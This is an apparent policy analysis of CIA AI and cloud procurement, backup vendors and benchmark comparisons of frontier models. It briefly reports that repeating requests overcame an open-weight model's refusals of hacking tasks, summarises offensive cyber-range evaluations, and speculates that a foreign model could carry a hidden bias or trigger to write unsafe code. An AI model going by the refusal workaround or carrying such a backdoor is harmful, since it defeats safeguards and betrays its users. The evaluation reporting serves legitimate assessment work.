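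The CIA also planned to hire a company to help agencies choose among the five clouds, manage them and train their staff. Cornillie, in *CIA Competing Single-Award Cloud Integration Contract*, wrote that the CIA meant to give the job to a single contractor for up to seven years, and guessed that it might be worth $1 billion to $5 billion. This would create a new dependence, because an agency that reached all its clouds through one contractor's tools might find the contractor harder to replace than any of the clouds. Waschull's answer was to tie part of the contractor's fee to how well it helped the government choose.

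The public record does not show an agency moving a large system from Amazon to one of the other four, or how long such a move takes. The agencies had more choice for new work, but work already on Amazon's machines had to stay or go through a costly transfer. Agencies also had a reason to put new work on Amazon's machines, beside the data they already kept there.

If the final contract followed the draft, its first five years ended in late 2025. Before then, the CIA would have held an "open season" in which new companies could apply and existing ones could seek classified work. Public reports since 2025 do not show whether it did so, or whether any of the five companies has left. The office responsible, the Directorate of Digital Innovation, ran the 2019 briefing and has since become the Directorate of Mission Systems. Ratcliffe said in his June 2026 speech that the new directorate has given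 up hacking operations and the collection of public information to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure.

### The Acquisition Framework of February 2026

The CIA (2026) announced a new Acquisition Framework on 9 February, two months before Ellis's speech. A CIA official said slow purchasing had put off innovative companies and kept new technology from officers who needed it, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution* reports that many start-ups found the process so slow and opaque that they gave up.

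Efstathia Fragogiannis, the CIA's chief procurement executive, leads the reform. She joined in November 2025 after serving as director of contracts at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, Executive Gov reported. Ratcliffe credits the new framework and her post with shortening the process. FedScoop reported that the framework gives priority to commercial products. This suits frontier models because companies have already built them for other customers.

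The first of its two main changes is central vetting of vendors, which includes checking who owns a company and whom it buys from. This can take a lot of work. The 2020 cloud draft required questionnaires about outside suppliers of software and hardware, down to the third level of subcontractors. If three CIA offices wanted the same AI company's product, a central team could presumably vet the company once for all of them, but a mistaken rejection would also apply to all of them.

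The second change is faster security approval of the product itself. The CIA promised to reduce the time between defining what a mission needs and receiving "operating authority". This is the right period to measure because an officer can't use a tool until it has that approval. Sharing approvals could also help. The 2019 *Cloud Computing Strategy* from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, called on agencies to share their security assessments so that one could trust another's. NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing AI, which serve the same aim.

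Ratcliffe described the rest of the reform in June. He admitted that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with", partly because of its security rules and partly because different offices approached the same company without coordinating. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. He has also delegated purchasing authority "to the lowest possible level", so that the people closest to a problem decide what to buy.

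Delegation should make buying faster, but it could leave the agency without backup suppliers. A team that needs a translation tool will choose the best one for its own work and has little reason to pay for a second. If ten teams do this, the CIA may end up with several AI vendors but only one for each task, or with all ten teams using the same popular model. Somebody at the centre would have to notice the gap and pay for backups. Ratcliffe did not mention backup suppliers in his speech.

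He mentioned an effort to standardise data across the agency. This received less attention than the purchasing reforms but may do more to make switching AI models easier, because engineers could connect a second model to the agency's files without rebuilding each connection.

### Ratcliffe's figures

Before Ratcliffe took office in January 2025, he said, buying a technology for use across the agency took "as long as 24 months" on average. A security assessment then took at least nine more, and the whole process often lasted three years or longer. The agency now aims to complete "most acquisitions within six months". He also reported nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which he said would previously have taken several years.

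These are the agency's own numbers, and nobody outside has publicly checked them. The goal is also unclear, because "acquisitions" might cover everything up to the security approval, as the February announcement did, or only the purchase, which he had just described as a separate stage. *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (Bennet, 2026) likewise describes six months as the target for the acquisition process. If the assessment comes afterwards and still takes nine months, the total would be 15 months, which is less than half the old time but long enough for a leading AI model to become outdated.

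The figure of 400 shows little about speed, because it counts the purchases the agency finished, not how long each one took. An agency could finish 400 purchases in six months even if it had started them all two years earlier. Ratcliffe also did not separate AI models from other products, or large systems from small ones. Buying 400 software licences for single offices would be a much smaller achievement than putting four frontier models on a top secret network.

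The nine months for security match the 270 days that the CIA gave cloud companies in 2019 to get a top secret service running. That target had apparently become the minimum by the time Ratcliffe arrived. The two periods do not cover exactly the same steps, but the comparison suggests that security approval is hard to shorten by setting a deadline.

### When an agency loses its only model

Suppose an intelligence agency uses one company's model to translate and summarise intercepted messages, and loses access to it on 1 January 2027. How soon its analysts have a working model again depends on what the agency did beforehand. The times in this example come from Ratcliffe's figures.

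| Position on 1 January 2027 | Work remaining | Model available again |
|---|---|---|
| No second vendor, old times | 24 months to buy, 9 for security | 1 October 2029 (33 months) |
| No second vendor, new goal, if it covers only buying | 6 months to buy, 9 for security | 1 April 2028 (15 months) |
| No second vendor, new goal, if it covers everything | 6 months in all | 1 July 2027 (6 months) |
| Second vendor under contract, model not approved | 9 months for security | 1 October 2027 (9 months) |
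| Second model approved and in use | move the remaining work across | within days |

Under the old purchasing times, a model would be several generations old when it reached the agency. The new goal is a large improvement, but a war could still begin and end in the half year that analysts would wait for a model.

An agency that has signed a contract with a second vendor has saved up to 24 months of buying. But its analysts cannot use the second model on secret work until it receives an authority to operate, which takes nine months. The 2020 cloud draft also required each system to have a documented security approval from the agency ordering it before any customer could use it.

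Approving a second model is not enough to produce the result in the last row either. If nobody has used that model, the agency will still have to do the retraining and rebuilding that made Claude slow to replace at the Pentagon. The second vendor also needs enough computing capacity, because a system that normally handles a tenth of the messages will be overwhelmed if it suddenly receives all of them. The agency could reduce these problems by sending the second model a regular share of real work and agreeing in advance on extra capacity.

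The old total of 33 months is probably too pessimistic for an emergency. It describes ordinary purchases for the whole agency, and officials who had just lost an important tool would give priority to replacing it. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, though it could keep using Claude on some systems in the meantime. The agency in the example might also get by with an older model, an open-weight model or human translators. But nine months was Ratcliffe's minimum for a security assessment, so the fourth row could be too optimistic.

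The 2020 draft shows why an agency may not get a second model approved in advance. The CIA would decide which services to assess first based on factors including mission need, customer demand and the quality of the company's paperwork. A backup model ranks low on need and demand as long as the main one works. The agency could also remove a company from the contract for entering too few competitions for work, and a vendor that expects to be kept in reserve has little reason to keep bidding. These rules suit a buyer that wants value for money, but if the CIA applies similar ones to AI, it will have to make an exception for backups and pay a vendor partly for being ready.

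### What outsiders cannot see, and what Congress can

The CIA's purchases are hard to follow even when they are worth billions. The agency would not tell Cornillie how many companies had won the 2020 cloud contract, and the public learned the names from other reporters and the companies. Plans for the contractor that would manage the five clouds were posted on a website that requires registration. Even less information is public about AI. Outsiders cannot see which frontier models the CIA has approved, which networks they run on, whether any task has a second model ready, what the contracts let vendors forbid, or how the agency carried out NSPM-11's 120-day instruction.

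Keeping the list of models secret protects the agency. There is much less reason to hide the average time a security approval takes, since Ratcliffe has already given the old figure in a public speech.

ODNI's directive *ICD 801* sets out who inside the government must oversee and approve intelligence purchases. The House and Senate intelligence committees can see far more than the public. The National Security Act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" and to provide material they request about intelligence activities, with allowances for protecting the most sensitive sources and methods. The committees also review the CIA's classified budget and question its officials in closed hearings. Their members hear about particular models too. In June, Senator Warner passed on what the NSA's director had told him about Mythos.

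The committees could therefore ask for numbers missing from Ratcliffe's speech, such as how many of the 400 acquisitions were AI models and how long the latest one took from the first request to the authority to operate. They could also ask the CIA to stop using its main model for a few tasks for one day and report how much work its analysts finished. If the committees have done any of this, they have not made the answers public.

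## Whether one company's model can replace another's

Buying from several AI companies protects an agency only if one company's model can do another's work. Ellis thought it could, since he warned in April 2026 against "the trap of thinking that a single company possesses a significant advantage". On the day he spoke, one company did have a significant advantage in finding and exploiting software flaws, but it lasted about three weeks.

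### Anthropic's lead in April

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon after the company announced it on 7 April. AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and find hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

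According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, came second with an average of 16. An agency that lost Anthropic as a supplier in mid-April would therefore have lost the two models that performed best on the range.

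Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release something similar. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts and beaten Mythos Preview on some of the shorter challenges, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's mistake is understandable, because a company can only guess what its competitors are about to release.

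Mythos Preview then moved ahead again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a second, harder range. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", two of them in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

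Ellis was wrong about hacking on 9 April but mostly right by the end of the month. The CIA takes months to approve a model for secret work, so if it had chosen a supplier by the ranking in the week of 9 April, it would have received the model long after the ranking had changed.

These tests leave some doubt about whether GPT-5.5 could have replaced Mythos Preview for the NSA. AISI's ranges have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores do not show which model would do better against a well-guarded network. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 also had strict safeguards against hacking, so an agency needed a place in OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Axios reported that the company was helping federal agencies to join.

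### First place in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an overall score. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

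Models whose overall scores differ by only a point or two differ more on individual tasks. On 27 October, five companies each led at least one of the nine tests, and one new model changed the leader in four of them overnight.

| Test | What it measures | Leader on 27 October | Leader on 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects that end in memos, spreadsheets or presentations | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | same |
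| GDP.pdf | reasoning over long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | same |
| AutomationBench-AA | tasks in business software | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | same |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complex work through typed commands | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | same |
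| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research tasks | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| CritPt v2 | research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | same |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| HLE-Diamond | expert-level questions | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |

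The first two tests are the closest to an intelligence analyst's job, and Gemini 4 Carbon led neither. On AA-Briefcase it scored 1609, against 1812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the Elo system used for these ratings, a gap that size means Claude should win about three comparisons in four. An agency that switched to the overall leader on 28 October could have received worse memos. On GDP.pdf, even the top-scoring model met every requirement only 33 per cent of the time.

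The research group Epoch AI also found this pattern. It rated GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but below it on software engineering, 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The choice of tests also affects how models compare. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, it tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several of its tests, and Argon fell seven points behind Astra, although neither model had changed.

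A model's test score can depend more on how the test is run than on which company made the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup but 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's organisers that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The change of setup raised Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two companies' models on the standard setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent on the same test for an earlier model, but a buyer would have needed to know how the company ran the test before comparing that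 score with a rival's.

A supplier can also fall behind for months. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its cheaper Flash range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its best Flash model scored 41, while OpenAI's best model scored 53. An agency with Google as its only backup would have had a weak backup for much of 2026, then suddenly one of the best. Google also released both Gemini 4 models to selected users first, so not every customer could use them at first, despite their high scores.

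The late-2026 results support Ellis's claim if it means that no company's lead lasts, but not if it means that no company leads at all. An agency with one particular job can still find a model that is clearly best at it for a while.

### How often a model guesses

Two models with similar overall scores can behave very differently when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate, which is how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an admission that it does not know. In November, the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

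Suppose an analyst asks which brigade guards a foreign airfield, and the model does not have the answer. If it responds "I don't know," the analyst can try another source or the agency can collect the missing information, but a confident guess may go into an assessment, where it looks the same as a fact. If the analyst asked 100 questions that neither model could answer correctly, then at the rates seen in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 59 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 4.

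The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong, and a low rate does not make a model better at everything. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, and its net score of 46 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. An officer looking for leads to check might prefer Fable, while an analyst drafting a key judgment has more reason to prefer Carbon.

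The test measures a model's recall in subjects such as law, health and business. An intelligence agency would usually give the model documents to work from, which should reduce guessing. The agency's rates could therefore be very different, and it would have to measure them on its own material.

Guessing also makes it riskier to switch models in a hurry. Analysts who have spent a year with a model that gives no answer when it lacks the information will tend to trust any answer they get. If the agency replaces it with a model that guesses more often, this habit becomes dangerous, and nothing on the screen warns them that an answer is a guess.

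Staying with one company does not avoid the problem. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate was 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was tested on a slightly revised set of questions. An agency that accepted each OpenAI upgrade would have seen bigger changes than some customers see when they change supplier.

### Moving prompts and agents to another model

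Prompts written for one model may work less well with another. For example, if a team's current model pads summaries with speculation, the team might add an instruction to report only what the documents state. Another company's model might follow that instruction more literally and leave out an obvious inference. The team would have to find such problems one at a time, because the new model's summaries would still be fluent.

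Agents are harder to move to another model because they depend on how the model calls a database search, processes the result and ends the task. AI companies develop their own tools for running agents. For its ranking of coding agents, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Google's in Antigravity. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The scores show what an agency would get if it replaced the model and the tool together, but not how well Gemini would work in software built for Claude.

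If GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for it than in a standard one, an agency could lose much of the model's ability by running it in software adapted for another company's model. But a game-like reasoning test is very different from translating intercepts, so the size of the loss in intelligence work is unknown. The most direct evidence is the Pentagon's experience, where installing the new model took minutes but the rebuilding and retraining took months.

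The comparison also depends on budget. Most of these models have an effort setting that controls how much computing they do before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, for about $10 a task, and 35 at its lowest, for about $1. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of its own top score for $1.27 a task. An agency short of computing power on its classified network might therefore do better with the second-best company's cheaper model than with the best company's model on a low setting.

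Upgrades from the same supplier need testing too. GPT-6.2 Sol improved on GPT-6.1 Sol overall but scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out important facts. An agency can use the same tests of its own tasks on both upgrades and a rival's model, so some of the work of preparing to switch is work it should do anyway.

### When different models make the same mistake

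A second company's model could also check the first one's work, but only if the two do not make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time, so a much higher rate suggests that something is leading them to the same mistake.

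One study found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when two models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models, so if an agency buys the best model from each of several companies, those models are more likely to share errors than less accurate ones would be.

Kim and colleagues cautioned that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may pick them for the same reason a well-informed person would. Similarly, two analysts could both mistake one type of missile for a very similar one without having learned from the same bad textbook. The result for the agency is the same either way, because neither analyst corrects the other.

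An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If each model had failed 40 per cent of the questions at random, the chance of all 37 failing a given question would have been about two in a quadrillion. Some questions are much harder than others, which may explain some of the shared failures, but the models also chose the same wrong answers. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did. Some of the test's official answers were themselves wrong, so the models may have been right together on those questions.

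Both studies tested models that are now out of date, and multiple-choice questions are simpler than intelligence work. The studies' main lesson probably still applies, because companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text. Agreement between two models is weak confirmation, like agreement between two newspapers that may have used the same wire report, so an analyst still has to check the documents.

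When an agency has to change suppliers, it helps if the new model makes many of the same mistakes as the old one, because some of what analysts learned about when to distrust the old model will still be useful. A good emergency replacement may therefore be a poor independent check. An agency that wants both could use one company's model as the backup and a very different kind of model, or a person, for checking.

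### Open-weight models as a fallback

The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it once an agency has downloaded it. The agency can also use the model without sending data outside its own machines, and specialists can retrain it if it refuses legitimate work. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the leading open models, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals.

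Open models perform worse than the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best open models of mid-2026 with earlier closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Open models were catching up, since the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI warned that they might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

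Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British government's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any program on the target, while Kimi K3 made progress on many of the flaws but completed no such attacks.

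An agency that hunts software flaws would have lost the most serious kind of result by falling back on Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 averaged about as many steps on the range as Claude Opus 4.6, the best model AISI had tested before Mythos Preview. A fallback as good as the best model of five months earlier is much more useful than no fallback, particularly for an agency that would otherwise wait months for a replacement.

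The gap between open-weight models and the leader in general work depends on the tests used and on whether the weights can be downloaded. Artificial Analysis put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader under its old set of tests and 12 points behind under the new one. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model an agency could download in late October scored 32, less than Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which raised the best downloadable model's score from 32 to 46.

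All of these open models come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, GLM's developer Z.ai, and Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, according to TechInformed. In its assessment of an earlier Kimi model from November 2025, CAISI observed that more Chinese companies were becoming leading open-weight developers worldwide.

Running a Chinese model on an isolated American network removes the most obvious danger, that it will send secrets to Beijing, but the model keeps whatever its developer trained into it. It could describe Taiwan's politics in a way that favours China, or write slightly unsafe code when a prompt mentions an American agency. No public evidence shows that Kimi K3 writes unsafe code in this way, but testers cannot rule it out by reading the weights. The risk is much smaller in some jobs than in others, so an agency could reasonably use such a model to translate Spanish or sort files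 by subject, and keep it away from assessments of China and code that runs on secret systems.

An American open-weight model of similar quality would avoid the problem. The Pentagon has signed an agreement with Reflection, which wants to make such models. Until one exists, an agency has to choose between a better Chinese model and a weaker one from a developer it trusts more. Lawyers would also need to read Kimi K3's custom licence before an emergency, since a licence may limit what users can do even when the maker cannot stop them.

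### How much each extra vendor helps

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection an agency gains from each additional vendor, and where the gains stop. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance (c) each year of a common-cause loss, which takes away every vendor at once. In years without such a loss, suppose each of the agency's n vendors has a 10 per cent chance (q) of failing for reasons of its own.

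An agency loses all n vendors if the common cause strikes, with probability c, or if it doesn't but every vendor fails separately, each with probability q. The total chance is therefore c + (1 − c)qⁿ. With one vendor, this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.8 per cent.

| Vendors | Chance of losing all of them | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 28.6% |
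| 5 | 2.0% | 42.1% |

The second vendor reduces the risk by about three quarters, the third reduces it by less than one percentage point, and further vendors make almost no difference. Each new vendor divides the second part of the sum by ten but does not change the first part. The total cannot fall below 2 per cent, because adding vendors does not protect against an event that removes all of them.

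A government order counts in the first part of the sum only if it covers every vendor's models. The June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered only one company's models, so it counts in the second part.

A third vendor adds more protection if vendors fail often. Anthropic alone was the target of two government orders in the first half of 2026, so a failure rate of 10 per cent a year may be too low. At 30 per cent, the chance of losing every vendor is 10.8 per cent with two vendors and 4.6 per cent with three.

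The calculation also assumes that every vendor's model is ready to take over. If the second model is waiting for security approval half the time, its chance of being unavailable when needed rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the agency's chance of having no model rises from 3.0 to 7.4 per cent. Getting that model approved would reduce the risk more than signing a third vendor.

To reduce its chance of losing everything to below 2 per cent, an agency needs a fallback that can survive the common cause. A downloaded open-weight model could, since an order to American vendors would not delete it, although the same officials might tell the agency to stop using it. Suppose it remains usable in three out of four common-cause losses and otherwise fails as often as a vendor does. An agency with two vendors and this fallback would have a 0.6 per cent chance of losing everything, compared with 2.1 per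 cent with a third vendor instead. It would have to accept a weaker model during the emergency and pay for the chips and staff to keep it running.

The last column of the table gives the risk for an agency that spreads its work across companies without preparing backups. If it uses one vendor for translation, another for coding and a third for summaries, it loses at least one of those services in 28.6 per cent of years. With a single vendor for all three, it would lose service in only 11.8 per cent of years, but it would lose all three at once.
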